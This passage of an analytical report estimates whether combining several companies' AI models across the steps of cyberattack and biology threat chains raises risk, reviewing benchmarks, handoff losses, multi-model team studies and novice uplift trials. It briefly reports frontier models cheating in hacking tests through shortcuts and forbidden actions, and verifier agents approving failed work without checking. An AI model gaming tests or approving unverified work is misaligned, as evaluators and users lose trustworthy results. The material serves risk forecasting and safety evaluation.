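Here s₁ is success at the first tactic, and B is an AI system's result on a benchmark. P(s₂ | s₁, B) is the chance that an attacker who has an AI system with that result and has succeeded at the first tactic also succeeds at the second. Because each estimate assumes success at the previous tactic, the formula partly accounts for how steps affect each other, unlike a product of separate test scores.

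Nine cybersecurity specialists made these estimates for an attack on a small company with ransomware (software that locks files until the victim pays). They looked at benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and judged how much an AI system able to solve each one would change the attacker's chances. For the other eight kinds of attack, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts. A *Bayesian network*, a diagram of quantities linked by probabilities, combines the estimates, and repeated random sampling from it gives a range of possible losses.

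The researchers use one of two benchmarks for each step. They generally use Cybench, a set of 40 hacking competition puzzles, for steps that involve cryptography or inventive use of tools. BountyBench, a set of real vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards, covers exploitation and live systems.

Murray and colleagues describe their "state of the art" case as attackers with unrestricted access to "an AI with the current best capabilities". But the Cybench result, 55%, belongs to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the BountyBench result, 12.5%, belongs to OpenAI's o3 model running in the company's Codex tool. No single system in the study had both scores. The model therefore gives some steps of an attack to one company's system and the rest to another's, with no loss in between. This is a composite frontier, although the researchers present it as one AI. (They do note that their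 network could represent the use of several models.)

The mixture probably reflects the available data rather than a decision to count combinations. BountyBench's published scores dated from May 2025, before Sonnet 4.5 existed. If Sonnet 4.5 would have done at least as well as o3 on BountyBench, the composite was no better than Sonnet 4.5 alone, and the inputs may have been too low. Without a BountyBench score for Sonnet 4.5, nobody can tell how much of the estimated risk depends on combining the two models.

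Another simplification may affect the result more. The experts judged an AI system by the hardest task it could solve, assuming it could also solve all the easier ones. Real models can fail easy tasks and solve harder ones, so the researchers had to convert each model's results into a single level. For BountyBench, they ranked 47 tasks from easiest to hardest and added up the ranks of the tasks a model had solved. They then added up the ranks from 1 upward, stopping before the total exceeded that sum, and the last rank they added was the model's level. A model that had solved the tasks ranked 3, 8 and 20 would have a sum of 31. The ranks from 1 to 7 add up to 28 and those from 1 to 8 add up to 36, so its level would be 7. It would lose credit for tasks 8 and 20 and gain credit for six easier tasks it had failed. The procedure removes each system's uneven strengths within a benchmark, which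 a combination of models would draw on.

In seven of the nine cases, the estimated risk was higher with state-of-the-art AI than without AI. The size of the increase is very uncertain. For the ransomware attack, the specialists' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times those of the simulated experts. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

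### What the step-level data leave out

A clean comparison would test every leading model on every step with the same scaffolding, token limit and policy on refusals. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) comes close for other subjects, testing six models on five benchmarks with shared scaffolding and five runs per task. But its two hacking benchmarks are not part of the main comparison because they used data collected earlier from a different set of models.

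Developers' own reports don't supply the missing evidence. In the survey of Indian models, only GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 had scores on any of four hacking benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best reported score on three and tied for the best on the fourth, but a comparison of only two models is weak evidence of an overall lead.

Some tests have also stopped distinguishing the leading models. Lee and Brumley mention that early scores on CVE-Bench, a test of attacks on web applications, were no higher than 13%. By August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 93%. AISI found that the later version of Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest short-form tasks every time, and that GPT-5.5 did too once AISI removed the token limit. When two models both score close to 100%, a tester can't tell which is better. Tests that are too hard have the same problem. In *PACEbench* (2025), which used models from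 before 2026, almost all the successes were in the simplest of its scenarios, so the results showed little about which model was best at the later stages of an attack. A test can therefore distinguish the leaders only for a short time, after the first successes and before scores approach 100%.

AISI caps its short tasks at 2.5 million tokens to keep results comparable over time, but it reports that higher limits help recent models more than older ones. A low cap therefore makes the leading models look closer to the rest than they are, which would exaggerate the value of combining models.

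UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, while Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The published ranking therefore applies only to users whom the American safeguards don't stop. Cheating also makes rankings less reliable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five OpenAI and Anthropic models in an AISI study sometimes used shortcuts or forbidden actions in hacking tests. If one model cheats more often than another, its lead on a step may disappear when the tester closes the loophole.

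Many steps have no good test. Murray and colleagues found no suitable benchmark for social engineering, the deception of people to gain access, so they had to estimate its chance of success from unrelated hacking tasks. AISI's ranges start after the attacker has got into the network, and they have no active defenders or penalty for setting off alarms. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that existing evaluations don't adequately cover reconnaissance, avoiding detection and keeping access to a system. The best-tested steps, which involve finding and exploiting flaws, all depend heavily on software skills, so a different model would be most likely to lead on the untested steps.

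Modellers have to guess where no test exists. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) gives the chance of success at each phase for six kinds of attack. One set of figures comes from earlier research, and the rest are the paper's own estimates. Two methods of calculating the chance of completing a whole chain gave answers that differed about sevenfold. Combining models had a much smaller effect, only about doubling the chance of success even in the earlier, favourable example of three uneven models. At present, better data on the steps would improve a forecast of cyberattack risk more than deciding whether to count combinations would.

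No published study appears to have given each step of a threat chain to the model that does best on it and compared the result with the best single model. The closest evidence is an observation from the research organisation RAND. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) used two Anthropic models to attempt hacking exercises that people had struggled with in an earlier study. One model took advantage of progress that a different model had left behind, which saved time and money. But the models solved each exercise in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total, so the exercises were too easy to show whether a combination of models can do something that neither can do alone.

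All of this evidence concerns cyberattacks, and AISI cautions that its results support no conclusions about other capabilities. Combining models may help more in biological projects than in cyberattacks, because the stages draw on less similar skills, such as reading scientific literature, designing experiments and solving problems in a laboratory. It may also help less, if one physical step stops every user regardless of the model. Overall trends, like those in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, show how fast the best models are improving in a domain, but a forecaster would need scores for several developers' models at each stage to tell whether the leading model changes from stage to stage.

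## What is lost when work passes from one model to another?

The estimates of the composite frontier so far leave out what can go wrong in a *handoff*, the passing of unfinished work from one model to another. Scores on single steps don't measure some of these failures. The *retention rate*, h, is the probability that a handoff does not ruin the work. If h is close to 1, the composite frontier is a fair guide to what a person with several models can do, but if h is much lower, the person may do better with one model.

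### What a handoff can cost

The most obvious loss is context. A model that has worked on a problem for an hour has a record of what it tried, what failed and why it made each choice, but the next model gets only what someone passes on. *TeamBench* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss by splitting tasks, mostly software repairs, among three roles. A planner reads the full requirements, an executor sees only a short brief and does the work, and a verifier approves or rejects the result. The planners' messages contained 79% of the critical terms in the requirements, but only 24% appeared in the executors' commands and results. An executor can follow an instruction without repeating its words, so the true loss is probably smaller.

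Some context never gets written down because it seems too obvious. In *The Collaboration Gap* (2025), Davidson, Fourney and colleagues had pairs of models find a route through a maze when each could see only about half of it. In one run with two copies of Grok 3, one copy gave positions as row and column, and the other read them as column and row. The start and the goal had the same coordinates either way, so the mistake was not immediately obvious. Even identical models can therefore misunderstand each other, but the odds of any conflict were 40% lower for identical pairs than for pairs of different models.

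Work can also be lost when one model produces a file that the next model's software can't read, or a record too long for the next model to take in. In *TeamBench*, several small open-weight models did even worse in teams than alone, mainly because they called tools incorrectly or ran out of room for text.

A receiving model may also accept its predecessor's errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a small error in the instructions of the first agent in a workflow. When the agents worked in a chain, the error spread from one to the next, and an agent was more likely to adopt it after repeated exposure.

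Handoffs also take time. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted a coding model at 181 points in 75 software repairs and had a second model finish each job. Second models that received only the files had to work out what the first had done. With a full record of the earlier work, the median second model needed 57–59% fewer actions and tool results. The extra computing also costs money, but the average bill in the coding experiments described below was under two dollars a task, which would hardly deter someone with a serious project.

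Each additional company requires another account and adds another chance that someone notices the project and closes the account halfway through. If three companies each had an independent 5% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one did would be 14%. However, each company sees only part of the work, and that part may look harmless, so using more companies could raise or lower the risk of discovery. An open-weight model run on the person's own computer needs no account.

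Time and money mainly limit how often a person can try. The other losses can ruin an attempt, and h combines them in one number.

### How much loss the composite can bear

In the earlier example, each of three models had a 30.2% chance of completing a four-step chain, and the composite had a 58.3% chance. The composite uses Model A for step 1, B for step 2, C for step 3 and B again for step 4, so it needs three handoffs. If each handoff independently succeeds with probability h:

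chance of success = 0.583 × h³

This reaches the 50% threshold only if h is at least 0.95, meaning that no more than one handoff in twenty is ruined.

A person could also switch less often. In the best plan with one handoff, Model C does the first three steps and Model B does the last, for a chance of 0.403 × h. With two handoffs, the best chance is 0.454 × h².

| Retention rate (h) | Three handoffs | Two handoffs | One handoff | One model throughout |
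|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 58.3% | 45.4% | 40.3% | 30.2% |
| 0.95 | 50.0% | 40.9% | 38.3% | 30.2% |
| 0.90 | 42.5% | 36.7% | 36.3% | 30.2% |
| 0.80 | 29.9% | 29.0% | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| 0.70 | 20.0% | 22.2% | 28.2% | 30.2% |

The full composite is the best plan when h is above about 0.83. Between 0.75 and 0.83 the one-handoff plan is best, and below 0.75 the person should stay with one model. Two handoffs are never best in this example, because whenever two are better than one, three are better than two.

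Friction therefore shrinks the composite in steps, and the best plan goes from three handoffs directly to one. By then, combining models has lost most of its advantage. Between 0.75 and 0.83, it adds at most about 3 percentage points to what a single model achieves.

Giving one step in the middle of the chain to a specialist takes two handoffs, there and back, so the specialist must be at least 1/h² times as likely to succeed at that step as the main model, or 1.23 times if h is 0.9. A step at the beginning or end of the chain needs only one handoff, which lowers the threshold to 1/h, or 1.11 times. Combining models is most useful when each model's strengths cover neighbouring steps, because a few switches then capture most of the gain.

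### Switching models in the middle of a task

The closest measurements of h come from coding. In *The Handoff Tax*, Ganz, Nacson and colleagues (2026) gave models 500 real software faults to repair and tested switching models at seven points in the first half of a typical run. They paired a cheap model with a stronger one from the same company (Claude Haiku 4.5 with Opus 4.7, and GPT-5.6 Luna with GPT-5.6 Sol). The second model always received the edited files, either alone or with a summary or the full record of the first model's work.

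The table shows the percentage of faults repaired when the stronger model took over, counting only tasks still unfinished at the switch. The last two rows give the stronger model's success rate after a handoff divided by its success rate alone, which is a rough estimate of h.

| | Claude pair | GPT-5.6 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model alone | 60.7% | 58.7% |
| Stronger model alone | 79.2% | 83.7% |
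| Stronger model takes over, with full record | 69.2% | 67.5% |
| Stronger model takes over, with files only | 72.4% | 79.7% |
| Implied h, full record | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Implied h, files only | 0.91 | 0.95 |

These estimates fall in the range where h decides the outcome. In the three-model example, an h of 0.87 would give the full composite a 38% chance of success, and at 0.81 the person would do better with a single handoff. The composite reaches the 50% threshold only with the best of the four estimates.

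The estimates are probably too low for a composite frontier, because they include the weaker model's mistakes as well as what is lost in the handoff. In a composite, each step goes to the model that does it best, so the next model should start from better work. But both models in each pair came from the same company and used identical tools, and a handoff between models from different companies could go worse.

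For the Claude pair, abandoning the weaker model's attempt and starting again with Opus 4.7 solved more tasks than a takeover with the full record. It also cost less, averaging $0.90 a task, including the abandoned work, compared with $1.61. Someone who needs several specialist models can't simply restart with one of them, because no single model is good at every step.

The results were better when the stronger model went first. Haiku 4.5 repaired 65.6% of the faults when it took over from Opus 4.7 with the full record, 60.9% when it took over without the record, and 54.6% alone. The GPT-5.6 pair showed the same pattern. The record helps the successor when the stronger model goes first, but seems to mislead it when the weaker model does.

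The three successor models in KC and Budathoki's experiment also did better with the full record, solving 6 to 15 percentage points more of the tasks than with the files alone. All three were open-weight models broadly similar in size to their predecessor. Neither experiment quite matches a composite, in which each model is the better one at its own step. The second model would need the first one's findings but might do better without its guesses about what to do next.

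The loss from a handoff also depends on the kind of work. Ganz and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol, after taking over from Luna, recovered 96% of the difference between the two models on questions that require searching the web, compared with 36% in coding. A list of facts is easier to build on than a half-finished program with a wrong idea in it. By this measure, a chain whose early steps gather information should lose less than one in which every step modifies the same software.

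The best evidence on switching between different companies' models comes from short conversations. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tested every ordered pair of nine models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. One model handled every turn but the last, and the other handled the last. They compared the result with how the second model did when it had written the whole conversation itself.

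Of the 144 switches across two tests, 34 had a statistically clear effect, and 25 of those were improvements. Most of the improvements came on a test of following accumulated instructions, where two of the weaker models, GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better when almost any other model had started the conversation. The largest gain was 13 percentage points and the largest loss was about 8. No switch had a clear effect when GPT-5.2 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 finished the conversation.

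This is encouraging for someone who wants to combine strong models, but the second model wrote only one turn, and losses can accumulate more over a long project. Even with one turn, the second model sometimes stuck to its predecessor's earlier answers on a reading test, although it could still see the original passage. This shows part of how such losses arise.

The quality of the first model's work may matter more than whether the two models belong to the same family. In *Reasoning Relay*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had small models finish mathematical solutions that larger ones had begun, and concluded that crossing families often hurts. Their figures don't clearly support this. Llama 8B did better at all three switching points when it continued from a Google Gemma model than from the larger Llama 70B. Gemma 1B also did better continuing from the Gemma model. Family explains only the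 Gemma 1B result, while the quality of the start explains both, because the Gemma model was the more accurate of the two starters.

### Teams of different models

In a mixed team, the models' complementary strengths have to outweigh what is lost in working together. In *TeamBench*, Kim and colleagues took one compact model each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI and tried all 27 ways of assigning them to the roles of planner, executor and verifier. The best mixed team they highlight, a Google planner with an Anthropic executor and verifier, completed 26.7% of its tasks. The all-Anthropic team completed 22.7% and cost almost twice as much.

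With 25 tasks and three runs of each, the difference was 20 successes against 17. Picking the best of 27 teams also selects for luck, and a team's rank in one set of runs barely predicted its rank in the next. Mixing models from different companies did no obvious damage in this test. There is little evidence that it increased success, though the cost saving is clearer.

Mixed teams of models do worse when they have to act together in real time. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put three models at a time into a survival game in which they gather materials, build and fight. Some tasks need two or more players to act at once or in quick succession. The researchers compared six mixed teams with the average result of the same models in teams of identical copies. All six scored lower on the coordinated tasks, by 3.3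 percentage points on average, while the average score on ordinary tasks rose by 1.1 points. The loss is large relative to the 6.9% that 13 models averaged in single-model teams on the coordinated tasks at this difficulty.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Teams in which one model directed the others scored 12.6 percentage points below teams made up only of the strong model. Teams whose members debated as equals scored 2.0 points higher, a gain the researchers attribute largely to the strongest member. These comparisons are less favourable to mixing than the survival game's because their baseline is the strong model instead of an average. That is the right baseline for a composite frontier, which has to beat the best single model. But the teams combined strong and weak models, whereas a composite needs models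 that are each strong at something.

The clearest gains come when models work in parallel. On a test of formal logic, *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that eight agents running a mix of models scored up to 14.28 percentage points higher than eight agents running the best single model. The agents voted on answers or debated them, so no agent had to continue another's unfinished work. *Which Models Work Well Together?* (2026) finds that choosing models partly because they make different errors works better than choosing only the best individual models. Both results support having several models attempt the same step instead of dividing the steps between them.

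The structure of the task may matter more than the mixture of models. In their main experiments, Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team design, giving each team the same total computing budget as a single agent. On financial analysis, where agents can study different sources separately, the best team design raised the average score from 34.9% to 63.1%. In a crafting game where each move depends on the last, a single agent scored 56.8% and the team designs scored between 17.0% and 34.6%.

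The crafting game overstates how much a composite would lose on a threat chain, although both tasks are sequential. The teams failed partly because they split jobs of only a few moves unnecessarily, for example by having one agent look up a recipe and another check the inventory. A composite would switch models only between major steps, where the work already divides naturally.

### Why checking often fails to stop an error

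A person who keeps a copy of the work can repeat a failed handoff if they notice the failure. If h, the probability that a handoff succeeds, is 0.8, one independent second try would raise it to 1 − 0.2², or 0.96. The full composite's chance of completing the chain would then rise from 30% to 52%.

In *TeamBench*, however, verifiers approved 49% of the submissions that an automatic test had failed. This falls to 22% if the many runs in which the verifier gave no verdict are counted as rejections. Some verifiers approved the work without looking at the evidence, and others just repeated the executor's statement that it had finished. If a checker misses half of the ruined handoffs, a second try raises h only from 0.8 to 0.88, and the composite's chance is 40%.

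Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose agents worked separately without checking each other, compared with 4.4-fold when a coordinator reviewed the work. These multiples come from an analysis of the agents' written records and measure the extra work that poor coordination causes. Success rates differed much less, at 46.6% for a single agent, 37.0% for the unchecked teams and 46.3% for the teams with a coordinator. On average, checking roughly offset the damage from dividing the work but did not make teams better than a single agent.

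Forecasters could eventually estimate such losses without running every combination of models. Yu, Lu and colleagues (*From Local Errors to System Failures*, 2026) measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used the results to predict how errors spread through a whole system. The rank correlation between predicted and observed results averaged 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. They tested only three models, all from the Qwen family, so it is unclear whether the method works for handoffs between different companies' models.

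### Tools that make handoffs cheaper

Software developers want to switch models mainly to save money, and toolmakers are making it easier. Coding tools such as Codex, Claude Code and Kiro let a user change models during a task with one command. *AgentOpt v0.1 Technical Report* (Hua, Karne and colleagues, 2026) describes a free software package that lets a developer list candidate models for each role in a workflow, then tries out combinations automatically. The package intercepts the requests that the workflow sends to models, so the developer needs to change little of the workflow.

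Common interfaces help with mismatched formats. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardizes how models connect to tools, and the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) standardizes how agents exchange messages. Davidson and colleagues doubt that such standards will be enough, because nobody can define a protocol for every situation in advance or force independent parties to follow it. Enforcement is a minor problem when one person controls all the models, but a protocol can still leave details unspecified. For example, a message can follow the standard and include coordinates without making clear which number is the row.

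Shared files alone preserve much of the work. In coding, the second model can open the edited program and run its tests, whichever company built the first model. Short notes can add some of the missing context. KC and Budathoki tested notes with fixed fields for details such as the files changed, the tests run and the remaining uncertainty. The median starting prompt was about 10,000 characters long with these notes, compared with 87,000 with a full record, and the notes cut the total text that successor models had to process by 42–60%. Such notes mainly save time and only sometimes prevent a failed handoff. The improvement in solved tasks was statistically clear for only one of the three successor models.

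These tools handle the mechanical work of a handoff, so h should rise as developers adopt them. They help less with wrong ideas and unstated assumptions, which caused much of the trouble in the experiments. Users also still need accounts and still risk discovery, since the company behind the interface can monitor use.

### Is integration a subtask with its own leader?

A strong model could manage the handoffs itself by dividing up the project, briefing the specialists, checking their results and joining the pieces. Integration then becomes one more subtask, which a forecaster would assign, like any other, to the model that does it best. If that model has a chance c of integrating the work successfully, the composite's chance of success in the three-model example is 0.583 × c, so c has to be at least 0.86 to reach the threshold.

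The model that does best on separate tests can be a poor integrator. Hua and colleagues tested 81 combinations of planner and solver on questions that require searching for several facts. Claude Opus 4.6 was the strongest model by itself but the worst planner. It often answered from memory without passing the question to the solver, which had the search tools. The system scored 31.7% with Opus in both roles, and 74.3% when Ministral 3 8B, a small and cheap model, replaced Opus as the planner. This doesn't show that Opus needed another model, because a single Opus agent with direct access to the search tools might have done as well as the winning pair.

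Skill at working with others also varies separately from other skills. On the hardest setting of the survival game, GPT-5.4 scored twice as high as the small Gemma 4 26B on ordinary tasks (11.8% to 5.9%) but less than half as high on coordinated ones (4.2% to 9.5%). However, Gemini 3.1 Pro led on both, with 13.8% and 17.5%, so a person who picked the best overall player would also have got the best coordinator.

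Researchers disagree about how strong an integrator has to be. *Dr. MAS* (2026) kept a larger model in charge of two smaller ones on search tasks and got nearly the same results as with three larger models, at 41.8% lower cost. In Kim, Gu and colleagues' web research tests, strong workers mattered more than a strong coordinator for all three companies' models. *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments* (2026) could reconcile these results, since it found that the role that limits the team depends on the domain. On a medical records test, upgrading the open-weight planner improved results by 29.0% and upgrading the executor improved them by 3.0%. On financial, mathematical and tool-use tests, the executor mattered at least as much as the planner.

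The result also depends on which model goes first. Davidson and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini together scored 0.77 when o3 opened the conversation and 0.62 when GPT-4.1 mini did, on a scale where 1 means reaching the goal. When o3 went first, it set out a coordinate system and asked for the missing information, but when it went second, it tended to copy its partner's looser style. A strong integrator therefore seems more useful at the start of a project than when brought in later to fix it.

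A model working alone needs some of the same integration skill to keep a long project coherent, which may be why some models do well on short hacking tasks but badly on long attacks. If the model that leads on long projects is also the best integrator, the natural combination is for that model to do most of the work and call a specialist only for the one or two steps where the specialist's advantage outweighs what is lost in the handoffs.

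## Can a person tell which model to use for which step?

The composite frontier assumes that the user knows which model is best for each step. Automated routers use records of past results to choose a model, but a person starting an unfamiliar project usually has no such records and must rely on judgement.

The earlier example of three equally good models shows how much that judgement matters. Each model has a 30.2% chance of completing the four-step chain, and the composite has a 58.3% chance. Suppose a person sometimes picks the best model for a step and otherwise picks one of the other two at random. The table ignores handoff losses.

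| How often the person picks the best model for a step | Chance of completing the chain |
|---|---|
| One time in three (guessing) | 31.5% |
| Half the time | 37.1% |
| Two times in three | 43.4% |
| 80% of the time | 49.0% |
| 90% of the time | 53.5% |
| Always | 58.3% |

Guessing which model to use for each step is barely better than staying with one model, and even a small loss from handoffs between models would make guessing the worse option. To reach a 50% threshold, the person has to choose the right model about 82% of the time.

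### Consultants who trusted a wrong answer

The experiment that introduced the phrase "jagged technological frontier" tested the simpler choice between relying on one model and relying on oneself. Dell'Acqua and colleagues recruited 758 consultants from Boston Consulting Group, measured their starting performance and randomly assigned them to three groups. One group worked without AI, another had GPT-4, and the third had GPT-4 and a brief overview of prompt engineering, the skill of wording requests to a model.

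One assignment was to develop a new product and plan its launch, which GPT-4 could do well. Consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more subtasks, worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 32% higher. The other assignment was a brand strategy case that required combining a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed an important point in the interviews. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants reached the right answer, compared with 70.6% of those with GPT-4 alone and 60% of those with GPT-4 and the overview. On average, the two AI groups scored about 19 percentage points lower than the group without AI.

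If the consultants with GPT-4 had known when to ignore it, they would have matched the group without AI, so the 19-point fall reflects poor judgement about when to use the tool. According to Harvard Business School, the consultants tended to trust GPT-4's analysis and follow it to the wrong conclusion, and they had no obvious sign that this task was beyond the model. They were experienced professionals doing familiar kinds of work. The overview didn't teach them when to distrust an answer, and it may have made them more confident in the model.

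GPT-4 is several generations old, so the size of the fall doesn't show how current models would do on the same case. But people could make the same mistake with any model that gives convincing wrong answers. Choosing among several models is probably harder than the choice the consultants faced, since they at least knew their own abilities.

### Reliability that the user cannot see

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans explains why even a sensible user can make this mistake. Gans places all possible tasks along a line. The AI model knows the right answer at scattered points and estimates the answers in between. For a task x between two known points u and v, the expected error is:

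error = (x − u)(v − x) / (v − u)

The error is zero at the known points and largest halfway between them, and wider gaps have larger errors. The user doesn't know where the points are, so two tasks that look alike to them may have very different errors.

A good average can mislead because most tasks fall in the longer gaps between known points. Gans compares the model to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres, but someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the walk on the long spans, so the span they are on averages 6.8 metres. If the known points are scattered at random, the average task lies in a gap twice as long as the average gap. A benchmark that samples every gap equally would then show half the error that users experience.

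Gans also calculates the value of seeing a model's error on each task in advance. A perfect answer is worth 1, declining to use the model is worth 0, and an answer with an error of q is worth no more than declining. A "blind" user must use the model for every task or none, while a "calibrated" user sees the error on each task and skips the bad ones. If the average error equals q, Gans's formulas give the blind user 0 per task and the calibrated user 0.34. If the model improves until its average error is a third of q, the values are 0.67 and 0.68. Knowing where a model fails therefore helps much more when the model is mediocre than when it is good.

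The same reasoning applies to choosing between two modes of a model, such as a fast mode and a slower, more expensive reasoning mode. Gans proves that a calibrated user who picks the better mode for each task does at least as well as someone who always uses one mode, and strictly better if the best mode varies by task. This is the composite inequality again, and it depends on the user seeing each option's error.

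Users can learn where a model is reliable by checking its answers and assuming that similar tasks have similar errors. Gans derives a limit on how fast they can learn this. Someone who repeats a narrow kind of work learns quickly, but for varied, open-ended work the number of checks needed grows rapidly. A person doing a one-off project with very different steps gets little practice at any of them and has to learn about each model separately.

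What users learn about models also goes out of date. Cautious users stop giving a model the kinds of task it has failed, so they don't find out when a new version can do them. Gans calls this the abstention trap. An improvement on tasks unlike those a user normally tries doesn't affect that user's choices until they experiment. At the recent pace of releases, a user's knowledge of which model was best at a step could be out of date before the project ended.

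This is theory, and the exact values depend on convenient assumptions, such as that known points are scattered randomly. Trials with real users are better evidence of how well people choose.

### Novices working on a computer

Two controlled trials published in February 2026 gave novices access to several companies' models. Both measured *uplift*, the improvement over what people can do with only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested 57 people who had little or no experience of complex biology experiments on questions from eight sets of biosecurity-related tests. They had 1.5 to 13 hours, depending on the test. Those in the AI condition could use any combination of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several other models.

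Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times more accurate than those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose roughly three and a half times, from about 5% to over 17%. Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four tests with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

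However, the models often did better without the novices.

| Test | Novices with models | Models alone |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 25.3% | 49.2% |
| Biology research skills (LAB-Bench) | 42.2% | 60.5% |
| Human pathogens | 41.3% | 41.1% on average |
| Expert knowledge (Humanity's Last Exam) | 27.8% | 10.7% on average, 21.1% for the best model |

On the molecular biology test, the novices would have nearly doubled their score by copying the answers the models gave on their own. Their clear win on Humanity's Last Exam is less convincing. It covered only 18 questions, and the researchers stopped collecting data early because a few participants had found questions posted online.

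On the molecular biology test and LAB-Bench, novices with access to several models did not match the models working on their own, let alone the combined best of those models. Gemini 2.5 Pro handled about a third of all messages, but Zhang and colleagues don't report which model the novices chose for each kind of question. No group in the trial had access to only one model, so the trial can't show whether having a choice helped or hurt.

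The novices' behaviour suggests that judging answers was a large part of the difficulty. About 83% tried to verify what the models told them, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing answers from different models. Novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, so some who deferred less were probably overruling correct answers. The novices were also overconfident, and answers they gave with 100% confidence were right only about 45% of the time. Most participants on the written tests were hourly staff with no bonus for correct answers, and someone with a strong motive might choose and check more carefully.

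### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices attempted five tasks with harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Half had only the internet, while the other half could also use any model from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. Those with models could switch between them or use several at once. Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models.

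Of the 77 people with models, 4 (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without them (6.6%). On the task with the largest difference in favour of models, 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. In a later analysis that pooled all five tasks, people with models were an estimated 1.42 times as likely to succeed on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They also got further on average, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked.

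So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. The researchers had expected completion rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Given the rates they found, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds only 36% of the time.

OpenAI's models produced 41.7% of the text that participants received, Google's 32.6% and Anthropic's 25.7%. This even split could mean that participants matched models to tasks or that they chose by habit. Participants who used the models more did not succeed more often on the one task with enough successes to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the group with models lost confidence in them between weeks two and eight.

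The usual explanation for the weak result is *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people acquire by doing or watching. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reanalysed the participants' conversations and found another cause: the models often gave incorrect advice. If every available model is wrong at a step, choosing between them doesn't help. If only one is right, a novice still has to recognise which one. The reanalysis also found that the advice became more accurate between mid-2025 and 2026, so the trial probably understates what newer models would add.

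The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) compares the two trials and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for laboratory work. When people combine models, part of the reason may be how quickly they can check the answers. Someone at a computer can compare several answers in minutes, but in a laboratory it may take days to discover that one was wrong.

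The choice of model can matter a lot even within one company. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares uplift studies, including a trial in which the uplift was 2.53 times with Claude Opus 4 and 1.70 times with Claude Sonnet 4.

### Would a leaderboard or a second opinion help?

A novice's easiest option is to consult a public leaderboard, which can usually identify a strong overall model but is less useful for choosing a different model for each step. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that performance varied greatly even between prediction tasks based on the same dataset, and that a model's knowledge of the general subject did not explain the variation. A high score in biology or coding may therefore be a poor guide to how well a model will perform at one particular step.

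The person could instead test the models on a few examples of the step. If one model succeeds 70% of the time and another 60%, the person would pick the better one about 68% of the time with 10 independent examples, settling ties by a coin toss, and about 85% of the time with 50. *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026) proposes a method that picks the most informative examples, so that fewer are needed. But someone still has to supply the correct answers, which a novice usually can't do.

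Nguyen, Liu and Senanayake (2026), in *CUPID in the Model Zoo*, don't need an answer key because they show users pairs of responses and learn from which one they prefer. This works when the user's preference is what matters, as with writing style, but it doesn't help a novice who prefers a confident wrong answer.

Many people already ask several models the same question. In the user research for *LLMartini* (2025), a tool for comparing and merging models' answers, 63% of users thought three to five models were enough. Users particularly valued "surprise", meaning unexpected information or unusually thorough answers, but a surprising answer may be wrong. Agreement between models is only partly reassuring, because models from different companies share many errors.

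A person who asks models which one to use is relying on the models' ability to predict their own success. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success on 1,140 short coding tasks before trying them. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most predicted better than chance which tasks they would solve. Such estimates help somewhat in deciding when to rely on a single model, but comparing models this way requires them to be overconfident by similar amounts. If one model predicts 90% and achieves 60%, while another predicts 80% and achieves 70%, a person who believes them will pick the worse one.

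### What experts can judge

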